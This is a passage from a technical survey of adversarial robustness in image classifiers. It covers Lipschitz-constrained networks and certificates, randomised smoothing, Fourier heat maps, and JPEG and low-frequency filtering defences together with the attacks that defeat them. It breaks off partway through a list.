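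On CIFAR-10, synthetic data made a larger difference. Adding four million images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%, while switching among the best orthogonal layers changed it by well under a point. On CIFAR-100, a million synthetic images added 8.9 points. These results fit an argument by Prach and Lampert (2025), who described a setting in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes exponentially more data. They concluded that a shortage of data also limits robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 more than their architecture does.

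### What norm-limited networks can represent

A limit on each layer's norm can also restrict which functions a network can represent. In 2018, Huster and co-authors pointed out that ReLU networks with such limits cannot represent the absolute value function |x| with a bound of 1, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. With a single hidden layer, the reason is short. Let

f(x) = Σ vᵢ · ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ),

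where the lists of weights v and w each have a Euclidean length of at most 1. Each unit switches on or off at one point, where it changes the slope of f by vᵢ|wᵢ|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these changes add up to at most ‖v‖ · ‖w‖ ≤ 1. But the slope of |x| rises from −1 to 1, a change of 2, so the best such a network can do is |x|/2.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that a norm-limited ReLU network with one output, however deep, must be linear if its slope has size 1 almost everywhere. The ideal score for a two-class problem is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues explain that a certificate based on this score equals the true distance. The score has a slope of size 1 almost everywhere, but it is linear only if the boundary is flat, so such a network can't represent it exactly when the boundary is curved.

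MaxMin avoids this restriction. A network using it can compute |x| exactly in three steps, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1. A linear layer copies x into two channels as x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin sorts them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a second linear layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. BRONet uses MaxMin throughout.

A suitable residual layer also works, even with ReLUs. In 2022, Meunier and co-authors introduced a layer of the form

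x − 2Aᵀ · ReLU(Ax + b) / ‖A‖²,

which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With A = 1 and b = 0 it gives x − 2 · ReLU(x), which is −|x|. Murari and co-authors proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any scalar function with a constant of 1. The restriction therefore applies to plain chains of norm-limited ReLU layers, not to ReLUs as such.

A classifier for ten classes has ten scores rather than one. Luo and colleagues show that when several functions are stacked into one, the square of the combined Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the squares of the individual constants. Ten scores, each with a constant of 1, can therefore have a joint constant of up to √10. The scalar theorem also does not guarantee that a network of practical size can learn the function from the available images.

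### Why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results are not interchangeable

Certified accuracy for these networks refers to perturbations limited in ℓ2, while most results for adversarial training use an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. On a CIFAR image with 3,072 values, a perturbation within that limit can have an ℓ2 size of

√3072 × 8/255 = 1.74,

about 12 times the usual certified radius of 0.14. Conversely, a certified ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers a change to all values at once only if each changes by less than 0.65/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. The same certificate does cover a change of 36 steps to a single value, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Neither guarantee implies the other.

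Even at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, an ℓ2 certificate must cover a radius of 0.435, slightly more than 108/255. BRONet certifies 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, so its certificates can cover at most 42.5% of images at ℓ∞ 2/255. Methods designed for ℓ∞ certify up to 62.7% at that limit with similar clean accuracy. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the ℓ2 radius rises to 1.74, which requires a margin of √2 × 1.74, or 2.46. No training image reached that margin in the experiment by Lai and colleagues.

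They also attacked BRONet with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. BRONet's accuracy was 68.8% at ℓ∞ 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255. Interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit can take when all pixels vary within their limits, certifies 35.3% at 8/255, though with a clean accuracy of only 48.9%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 45.8% at 8/255 in 2017. They used PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The gap is wider still if the 74% record that Brau and colleagues cite is for the same limit.

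Part of the gap comes from the attacks and certificates themselves. For a smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under an ℓ2 attack was 76.1% at 36/255 and 62.6% at 108/255, while certified accuracy was 69.9% and 40.4%. The true worst-case accuracy at each radius lies between the two figures. Stronger attacks or tighter certificates could narrow the 22-point difference at 108/255.

### Randomised smoothing

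Randomised smoothing gives ℓ2 certificates without any limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Near a flat decision boundary at distance ρ, the share of copies on the correct side is p = Φ(ρ/σ), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. Solving for the distance gives

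certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no other boundary with the same p can be closer, so the formula gives a valid radius for any classifier. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the original network.

In practice, p must be estimated from a finite number of copies. If all n copies receive the same answer, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.5, this bound gives a certified radius of 1.23 when n is 1,000 and 1.91 when n is 100,000. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one run of the network and has no sampling error. Hu and colleagues report that smoothing usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images.

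Smoothing has the advantage of working with any classifier, including transformers. Hu and colleagues chose a radius of 1 for ImageNet because it is common in the smoothing literature, but their table doesn't include a smoothed classifier. LipNeXt's 22.4% therefore shows progress among Lipschitz networks, but not whether they certify more images than smoothed classifiers do.

### LipSSD and object detection

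*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) applies Lipschitz layers to SSD, a convolutional object detector that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class in a single pass. It replaces SSD's convolutions with norm-limited ones, its ReLUs with a sorting activation and most of its max-pooling with pooling by Euclidean length. Most of the new convolutions have an orthonormal kernel matrix and a fixed divisor, as in Parseval networks. Lébé and colleagues describe their singular values as close to 1, but this method guarantees only that the values don't exceed 1.

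LipSSD leaves the part that predicts the boxes' positions unconstrained, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous quantities. The detector also discards overlapping boxes in a final step, which makes a certificate harder to derive. It therefore has no certificates, and all its robustness results come from testing it against attacks.

The table gives results on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object, for attacks of ℓ2 size 3. A perturbation of this size spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image would change each value by about 1.5/255. Results are mean average precision in per cent, where a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. SLipSSD is a variant with rescaled layers and a larger Lipschitz constant.

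| Detector | Clean | Attack on class predictions | Attack on box positions | Attack to hide objects | Attack to change labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 40.0 |
| LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 52.0 |

LipSSD lost 22 points of clean precision in exchange for robustness. Changing the temperature of the classification loss adjusts this trade-off. Lébé and colleagues multiply the scores by the temperature instead of dividing by it, so a higher temperature gives better clean precision and less robustness.

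LipSSD lost much less clean precision on two specialised datasets. On KITTI, which contains street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, its clean precision was 76.8%, compared with 79.8% for SSD. Under an attack of size 1 on the class predictions, LipSSD scored 65.3% and SSD 22.9%. On LARD, a dataset of simulated runway images for aircraft landing, LipSSD's clean precision was only 0.3 points below SSD's, but the same attack reduced LipSSD's precision to 22.4% and SSD's to 2.6%.

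Adversarial training and Lipschitz layers worked well together on Pascal VOC. Lébé and colleagues trained SSD and SLipSSD on attacks against class predictions and box positions, then tested both with perturbations of size 5. SLipSSD scored 3.6 and 1.4 points lower than SSD on the two attacks used in training, but 1.6 to 15.3 points higher on four other attacks, with the largest gain against the attack that changes labels. Training a LipSSD takes about twice as long as training an SSD, but the trained detectors run at the same speed.

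## Fourier heat maps of image classifiers, 2019

A Lipschitz bound limits the effect of every perturbation of a given size, but it doesn't show which perturbations do the most harm. To find out, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, 2019) and Tsuzuku and Sato (*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, 2018) independently added one wave at a time to test images and counted the changed predictions. This test covers the whole network, including its ReLUs and pooling steps, whereas the filter spectra of 2015 described single layers.

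### One frequency at a time

A Fourier basis perturbation is a pattern of parallel stripes with a single spatial frequency. On an N × N image, the wave with i cycles down and j cycles across is

U[m, n] = (√2/N) · cos(2π(im + jn)/N + φ),

where φ is the phase and the factor √2/N gives the wave an ℓ2 size of 1. (For a few special frequencies, such as the constant pattern, the factor is 1/N.) Yin and colleagues turn these waves into a Fourier heat map, a picture of a model's error with one point for each frequency:

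1. Fix a size v and a set of test images.
2. Choose a frequency (i, j) and add v · U to every image, with a random sign. In colour images, perturb each channel separately.
3. Classify the perturbed images and colour the point (i, j) by the error rate.
4. Repeat for every frequency, with the lowest frequencies at the centre of the map.

The heat maps use v = 4 for CIFAR-10 and v = 15.7 for ImageNet, where v is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation in each channel. On the 0–255 scale, the root-mean-square change per pixel in one channel is about 32 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for ImageNet, so the stripes are easy to see. Over all three channels, the CIFAR-10 perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 6.9, about four times the maximum under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The heat maps therefore measure how well a network tolerates strong, regular noise.

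Tsuzuku and Sato drew similar maps but put high frequencies at the centre, where Yin and colleagues put low ones. They also limited the ℓ∞ norm of the waves and counted changed predictions instead of errors.

### Ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks

Yin and colleagues compared three 28-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally, one on images with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.1 (about 25 on the 0–255 scale), and one adversarially. Each point on the maps is the error rate on 1,000 test images.

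The ordinary network was fragile at all but the lowest frequencies. *AugMix* (2019), which proposed a way of mixing transformed training images, found the same pattern in its own baseline, with error rates above 80% at high frequencies. Yin and colleagues' other two networks were far more robust at high frequencies but lost some robustness at the lowest.

Yin and colleagues confirmed this loss in a second test, using Gaussian noise filtered to a band of frequencies and rescaled to an ℓ2 norm of 8. For the narrowest low-frequency band, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either of the other two networks. For high-frequency bands, the ordinary network had the highest error rate.

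On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76% of clean images correctly, but adding some waves of size 15.7 reduced this to below 30%, and some of size 24 to below 10%. People can still recognise the objects in such images. The main ImageNet maps show only the central 63 × 63 of 224 × 224 frequencies, or waves with up to 31 cycles in each direction. Tsuzuku and Sato found that four ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively resistant to the highest. The description "fragile at all but the lowest frequencies" may therefore be too broad for large photographs.

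### The loss on fog and contrast

CIFAR-10-C is a benchmark of CIFAR-10 test images with common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the five levels. AutoAugment trains models on images altered by varied transformations, which an automatic search selected for accuracy on uncorrupted images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark contains both.

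| Test images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
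| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Noise training and adversarial training raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on fog by 17 to 18 points. Yin and colleagues explain this by the spectrum of each corruption, the average strength of each frequency in the difference between the corrupted and the clean image. Noise has much more of its energy at high frequencies than natural images do, and many kinds of blur mainly change high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes are concentrated at low frequencies. On this account, both kinds of training make a network rely on low frequencies instead of high ones, so it loses more accuracy when a corruption changes the low ones.

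Part of the adversarially trained network's loss arose because it was already 9 points worse on clean images. Relative to each network's own clean accuracy, the adversarially trained network lost 15 points on fog, the noise-trained network lost 22, and the ordinary one lost 6. On low contrast, the adversarially trained network lost 10 points and the ordinary one lost 14, so these averages show a clear trade-off for fog but not for contrast.

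A later test on photographs found a larger effect. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, trained networks on 25 ImageNet classes. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only from 84.6% to 81.8%, but it lowered accuracy on images with moderate fog from 44.6% to 13.7% and on low-contrast images from 40.9% to 18.5%.

The trade-off isn't inevitable, since a network trained with AutoAugment was more accurate than the ordinary network on every corruption except pixelation, and slightly more accurate on clean images. Yin and colleagues still found frequencies at which it was less robust than the ordinary network.

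### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

If spectra explained robustness completely, training on low-frequency noise should protect against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", a random sum of waves,

δ = Σ c[i, j] · U[i, j],

where each c[i, j] is an independent Gaussian number whose standard deviation matches the typical strength of fog at that frequency. The new network did become more robust to single low-frequency waves. But its accuracy on real fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe.

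Its accuracy averaged 75.5% over the five levels, not much better than the 71.9% of the network trained on white noise. Matching the spectrum of fog brought almost no benefit, and the heat map improved while performance was worse on the corruption it should have predicted.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the cause is the concentration of energy at low frequencies in natural images, which lets a network ignore high frequencies but not low ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) redrew the spectrum of fog on a logarithmic scale and revealed some high-frequency content that the original plot hides. That content can't explain the failure, however, because fog noise matched the strength of fog at every frequency.

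Yin and colleagues matched a marginal spectrum, which gives the typical strength of each wave but leaves out how the waves relate to each other. An image that is black except for one white pixel has equal strength at every frequency, as white noise has on average. The two look different because the phases in the single-pixel image line up the waves at one pixel and cancel them everywhere else. Fog noise has fog's typical strengths, but its coefficients are random and independent, so it lacks any structure that depends on several waves together.

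A marginal spectrum also leaves out how a corruption depends on the image. Halving the contrast of an image x with average brightness m adds the perturbation

δ = −(x − m)/2.

Apart from the constant part, δ has the same spectrum as the image at half the strength, but each wave in it has the opposite sign to the same wave in the image, so adding δ halves all the detail. Independent noise with the same spectrum would strengthen a given wave as often as it weakened it. A network that learns to ignore such noise may also learn to ignore low-frequency detail, which it needs most when contrast is low. The fog in the benchmark adds haze and lowers contrast, so this may partly explain why training on fog noise made performance worse.

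Vision transformers are a newer architecture that cuts an image into patches and relates them by attention instead of convolution. The survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that they rely strongly on low-frequency phase and that disturbing the phase harms them more than it harms convolutional networks.

### Why convolution favours single waves

Tsuzuku and Sato give a mathematical reason for expecting single waves to be effective. Take a chain of convolutional layers with circular padding, a stride of 1 and no ReLUs. At each frequency k, the whole chain multiplies the input channels by the product of the layers' matrices,

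H[k] = H_d[k] · … · H₂[k] · H₁[k],

so, as with a single layer, the worst-case gain is the largest singular value of any H[k]. A single wave at that frequency, with suitable strengths in the colour channels, reaches it.

Residual connections and batch normalisation don't change this argument, because they too act on each frequency separately at test time. A stride of s mixes groups of up to s² frequencies, so the worst-case perturbation becomes a combination of a few waves. For a general fully connected layer, the worst-case perturbation need not be made of a few waves at all.

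The argument also helps explain why heat maps show broad patches of high error instead of scattered points. The frequency response of a 3 × 3 filter has only nine terms and changes slowly with frequency. When Tsuzuku and Sato trained a 3 × 3 layer to respond as strongly as possible to one wave, it also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency.

However, the argument concerns the size of the change in a layer's output, not the final prediction. Many modern classifiers, including Wide ResNets, average each channel over all positions before the last layer. Without ReLUs, this averaging would cancel every wave except the constant pattern and a few frequencies that striding turns into a constant. ReLUs allow other waves to affect the scores by giving them a nonzero average. For example, cos θ averages to zero, but after a ReLU it averages to 1/π, or about 0.32. The linear theory makes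 it plausible that waves strongly disturb the hidden layers, but experiments are needed to show whether they change predictions.

In Tsuzuku and Sato's experiments on CIFAR-10, the most effective single Fourier wave, with pixel changes of at most 10/255, changed between 51% and 82% of the predictions of four convolutional networks. Random noise within the same limit changed 5% to 8%. The wave may have had a larger ℓ2 norm than the noise, but only by a factor of about 1.2 if the noise was uniform. Changing a single pixel by as much as possible had almost no effect.

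On ImageNet, one fixed wave changed 35% to 50% of the predictions of GoogLeNet, ResNet50, VGG16 and DenseNet, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise. Perturbations that earlier researchers had optimised on many images changed 46% to 65%, but computing them required access to a model. An attacker can find an effective wave just by trying frequencies and watching the predicted labels.

The fully connected networks that Tsuzuku and Sato tested had no comparable weak spots on most datasets, which fits their explanation. But the same waves had almost no effect on three of four convolutional networks for MNIST, so a convolutional structure alone is evidently not enough to make a network fragile.

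### The spectra of PGD perturbations

Yin and colleagues also attacked their networks with PGD and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. Those that fooled the ordinary network had energy spread across all frequencies, with far more at high frequencies than natural images have, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network had energy concentrated at low frequencies. Huang, Tao and colleagues found the same low-frequency concentration when they attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-20 in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022).

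Yin and colleagues concluded that adversarial perturbations are not strictly high-frequency and that defences that remove high frequencies, such as JPEG compression, should not be expected to stop a worst-case attack.

For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about g · δ, where g is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves inner products, so the same change is a sum over frequencies of the transformed gradient times the transformed perturbation. The magnitude of the transformed gradient at frequency k therefore measures how steeply the loss rises when a wave of that frequency is added in the most harmful phase. PGD builds its perturbations from such gradients, so the perturbations' spectra depend on the network and resemble its sensitivity across frequencies.

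Krishnamachari and colleagues measured networks' sensitivity to different frequencies from one gradient per image, without testing every frequency. Ordinary networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, low frequencies on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and middle frequencies on ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three. The gradient describes only very small perturbations, whereas a heat map uses large ones, but the two methods broadly agreed for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

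They also used the measure to test what causes the drop in accuracy on fog. During training, they penalised the share of the gradient's energy at middle and high frequencies, which made the network sensitive mainly to low ones. If low-frequency sensitivity alone caused the trade-off, this network should have done badly on fog and low contrast. In the 25-class experiment, it scored 46.7% on fog and 46.6% on low contrast, better than the ordinary network's 44.6% and 40.9%. The large losses after adversarial training must therefore have some further cause.

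Comparisons between spectra also depend on the scale. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, report that clean and adversarial images differ mainly at middle and high frequencies, even for adversarially trained networks. They plotted the ratio of the two spectra, while Yin and colleagues plotted the spectrum of the difference between the images. The two findings can both be true because natural images have so little energy at high frequencies that even a faint perturbation there gives a large ratio.

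### Combinations of frequencies

A heat map tests each wave separately, but an attacker can combine them. Near a given image, suppose that a score depends almost linearly on the input, and let g[k] be its slope along wave k. A single wave of size v changes the score by v · |g[k]|. The best combination of the same total size changes it by

v · √(g[1]² + g[2]² + …).

One channel of a CIFAR-10 image contains 1,024 perpendicular waves, counting both phases of each frequency. If the slopes along them are all equal, the best combination is √1024 = 32 times as effective as any single wave of the same size. A network could therefore withstand each individual wave of size 4, and so have a perfect heat map, but change its prediction under a combination of size 4/32 = 0.125. With three channels, the factor rises to 55. This is the same √n factor as in the weighted-sum explanation of adversarial examples.

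Fourier heat maps don't show that noise training and adversarial training differ in how well they protect against attacks. Both greatly improve the heat map at high frequencies, but Goodfellow and colleagues and Sutton and colleagues found that noise training gave little or no protection.

The random sign in the second step also covers only two opposite phases of each wave, and averaging over images hides which images are misclassified at which frequencies. A dark patch on the map is strong evidence of a weakness, but a bright patch does not guarantee that the classifier is robust at those frequencies.

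### Heat maps of current architectures

Researchers still use these methods, mostly to explain results on common corruptions. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) analysed ResNets in the Fourier domain, mainly on CIFAR-10, after removing 80% to 90% of their weights. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024) turned the test into a training method by adding single waves to training images. One version raised a ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet images from 25.9% to 33.4% but lowered its accuracy on clean images by one point. The method also improved the heat maps of a small transformer with convolutional layers at low and middle-to-high frequencies.

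*FastDINOv2* (2025) studied vision transformers that learn from unlabelled images, using 100 ImageNet classes. The method trains on low-resolution images for the first three quarters of training, then on full-resolution images with Gaussian noise in one random square patch. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a simple classifier on top of the learned features.

| Test images | Standard training | FastDINOv2 |
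|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 57.5 |
| Fog | 47.1 | 47.9 |
| Low contrast | 51.5 | 56.1 |
| Pixelation | 51.8 | 49.2 |

Noise patches without the low-resolution stage also raised accuracy on all three of noise, fog and low contrast, so the 2019 trade-off doesn't appear here. This may be because part of every training image stays free of noise, so the network can still learn from fine detail. However, the heat map shows higher error than the standard network at middle-to-high frequencies, though lower error at low and very high ones.

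Studies of attacks on transformers have reached different conclusions about which frequencies matter. Chen and colleagues removed the high frequencies from PGD examples on CIFAR-10 and found that the remaining low frequencies barely affected convolutional networks but lowered the accuracy of three kinds of vision transformer by 10 to 20 points. Krishnamachari and colleagues, however, found an ImageNet transformer sensitive to middle and high frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that PGD perturbations for another ImageNet transformer relied heavily on middle frequencies, and less on high frequencies than the perturbations for its CIFAR-10 network did. These studies differ in dataset, training and method, so they don't isolate the effect of the architecture.

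Noise spread over a band of frequencies is a common alternative to single waves. *The Shape of Events* (2026) trained an image classifier to rely more on edges and tested it with such noise on ImageNet. The classifier's advantage was mainly at high frequencies and was smaller at low and middle ones.

Results are mixed for models that answer questions about images. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) identified the frequencies at which two models were most sensitive to contrast, then added noise of equal strength in each band. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at those frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) instead found that about half of the answers changed with each type of noise (low-frequency, high-frequency and unfiltered). However, its formula doesn't rescale the noise after filtering, so the noise may have been stronger in some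 bands than in others, and the changed answers were not necessarily wrong.

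## Attacks and defences confined to a band of frequencies

Several defences rest on the idea that adversarial perturbations consist mostly of high frequencies, which a filter can remove before an image reaches the network. The filter should do little harm to clean images, because photographs have little energy at high frequencies. The idea fits heat maps showing that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are fragile at all but the lowest frequencies, and the success of Heravi and colleagues' blur against strong random noise. But an attacker can choose frequencies that the filter lets through, so a filter that works against random noise may fail against an attack.

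### JPEG compression as a defence

JPEG, the common format for photographs, works with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only real numbers. For a row of N values, the coefficient at frequency k is

X[k] = λ · Σ x[n] · cos(π(2n + 1)k/(2N)), summed over n from 0 to N − 1,

which measures a cosine with k/2 cycles over the row. With λ = √(1/N) for k = 0 and √(2/N) otherwise, the transform preserves length. JPEG compresses an image in three steps:

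1. Convert the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cut each into blocks of 8 × 8 values.
2. Compute the 64 DCT coefficients of each block.
3. Divide each coefficient by a step size and round to a whole number. The steps are larger for high frequencies, where people notice errors less.

At the common quality setting of 75, the standard step in the brightness channel is 8 for the constant pattern and 50 for the highest frequency. Adding 1 to all 64 values in a block raises the constant pattern's coefficient by 8, exactly one step, so the change survives rounding. A perturbation of the same length at the highest frequency also changes its coefficient by 8, which is less than a sixth of a step. This coefficient is usually close to zero in photographs, so rounding sets it to zero and removes the perturbation.

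In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) used FGSM to attack OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, and compressed the resulting images as JPGs at quality 75. The network's accuracy on clean images was 58%.

| FGSM size (ℓ∞) | Without JPEG | With JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23 | 48 |
| 5/255 | 11 | 26 |
| 10/255 | 9 | 17 |

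JPEG compression undid most of the damage from perturbations of size 1/255 and much less of the damage from larger ones. The quantization step sizes may explain this difference. If an FGSM perturbation spreads its energy evenly over a block, it changes each coefficient by roughly its ℓ∞ size in pixel levels. A change of 1 is less than half of every quantization step at quality 75, but a change of 10 is more than half the step at about a third of the frequencies.

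Dziugaite and colleagues checked whether any disturbance of the same strength would help. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to that image. Accuracy at 1/255 fell from 23% to 7%, so the benefit depends on where JPEG makes its changes. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit mainly to the suppression of high frequencies. Dziugaite and colleagues considered JPEG far from a solution, since even their largest perturbations were barely visible.

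### Attackers who know about the filter

The limits of a low-pass filter follow from its linearity. Let P be an ideal filter that keeps the low frequencies and deletes the rest, and let f be the network. The defended network computes

f(P(x + δ)) = f(Px + Pδ).

If δ contains only low frequencies, the filter leaves it unchanged (Pδ = δ). The defended network is therefore exactly as robust to low-frequency perturbations as f is on the filtered image.

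Restricting an attack to certain frequencies lengthens the perturbation it needs by a factor that depends on the gradient. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance ρ from the input, and a share s of the gradient's energy lies at the frequencies the filter keeps. By the same argument as for random subspaces, the shortest successful perturbation then has length ρ/√s. A low-pass defence therefore works well only if s is tiny, since even s = 1/4 only doubles the length the attacker needs.

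JPEG's rounding step is a second obstacle to attacks. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so an attack that differentiates through it gets a gradient of zero. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which perturbs photographs to protect them from deepfake generators, found that every pixel's gradient was zero with ordinary rounding and nonzero with a smooth substitute.

This is gradient masking, and attackers can get around it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the real filter to compute the prediction and a differentiable approximation to compute the gradient. The simplest approximation treats the filter as returning its input unchanged, which is nearly true of any filter that leaves clean images recognisable. Of the nine defences they examined from one conference, seven relied on unusable gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely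 and one partly. One of the broken defences, by Guo, Rana and co-authors, transformed ImageNet images before classification. Its accuracy fell to 0% under perturbations with a root-mean-square change of 0.005, about 1.3 levels on the 0–255 scale.

*Keep It Real* (2025) gives more recent figures for JPEG. The defended classifier classified 70.3% of clean images correctly. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, at three attack strengths.

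| Attack | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without access to the defence | 65.7 | 60.8 | 49.5 |
| PGD with access to the defence | 8.7 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| JPEG's gradient replaced by that of the identity | 18.7 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| JPEG's gradient replaced by that of a neural network | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

At the weakest strength, JPEG seems to remove almost all of an attack's success if the attack ignores it, but very little if the attack takes it into account. The last two rows also show that a crude approximation of the gradient can make a defence look better than it is.

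Heavier compression helps somewhat but lowers accuracy on clean images. *Feature Distillation* (2018) tested JPEG on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with the attack of Athalye and colleagues. Lowering the quality from 75 to 10 raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 45% but cut clean accuracy from 78% to 61%. The paper's explanation is that the attack puts a large perturbation into the lowest frequency, and removing it takes very large quantization steps, which also destroy the image's fine detail. The paper's modified version of JPEG reached up to 60% under the same attack and lost only 1 to 3 points on clean images. The 60% figure comes from one attack with 100 iterations, so it's an upper limit on the true robustness.

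### Perturbations restricted to low frequencies

The value of s for real networks has to be measured. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) did this for ImageNet in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* by taking the DCT of the whole image and allowing changes only to the lowest frequencies. On a 224 × 224 image, keeping the lowest eighth along each axis leaves 28 × 28 coefficients per colour channel, or 1/64 of the total. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack inside this subspace. The last column of the table gives their average squared errors, converted to root-mean-square changes on the 0–255 scale.

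| Frequencies kept along each axis | Dimensions | Success rate (%) | Change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100 | 1.3 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100 | 2.1 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5 | 3.2 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0 | 3.2 |

With 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack still fooled the network on every image, and its perturbation was only about 1.6 times as long as the unrestricted attack's. By Fawzi and colleagues' formula, a random subspace of the same size would require a perturbation 8 times as long. If the boundary were flat, a factor of 1.6 would mean that about 40% of the gradient's energy was in these lowest frequencies.

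Guo and colleagues restricted perturbations to low frequencies mainly for black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the network's outputs and has to try many random changes. These changes succeed more often at low frequencies. For the boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it step by step towards the original, the median number of queries to a ResNet-50 fell from 4,020 to 1,128. For an attack that estimates gradients from the network's loss to force a chosen wrong class, it fell from 22,389 to 12,444. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), another black-box attack, still draws its random changes from a low-frequency subspace, which contains 6.25% of the coefficients.

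The restricted attack also got past filters that the attacker knew nothing about. Guo and colleagues defended the ResNet-50 with JPEG compression at quality 75 or by reducing each colour value to 3 bits. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either defence. After 30,000 queries, the low-frequency version had reduced the average change to about 8 levels per colour value, which was small enough for them to count as a success.

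Filters have the same weakness outside image classification. In *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), which attacks classifiers of radio signals, a band-pass filter reduced the success of four standard attacks by 48 to 53 points, but that of an attack confined to the signal's own band by only 2.7 points. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) likewise reports that steering perturbations towards lower frequencies helped them survive JPEG compression in attacks on commercial models that describe images.

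### Low frequencies compared with other bands

A smaller search space might help an attacker regardless of which frequencies it contains. To test this, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compared perturbations restricted to the same number of DCT coefficients, taken from the lowest, middle or highest frequencies or chosen at random. They used the attack that had won a 2017 NeurIPS competition and ran it on 1,000 of the competition's ImageNet test images. The ℓ∞ limit was 16/255, or 32/255 when the attack aimed for a chosen class.

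Their targets were NasNet, which was trained ordinarily, and an adversarially trained classifier, which was tested both alone and behind the filters of the competition's four best defences. One filter was a neural network trained to remove perturbations, another applied median smoothing, and the other two resized, padded, shifted or rotated the image.

The low-frequency attack beat the other three restricted attacks every time, so the benefit doesn't come from a smaller search space alone. Whether it also beat the unrestricted attack depended on the target:

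- On the ordinary network, the restriction made the attack weaker.
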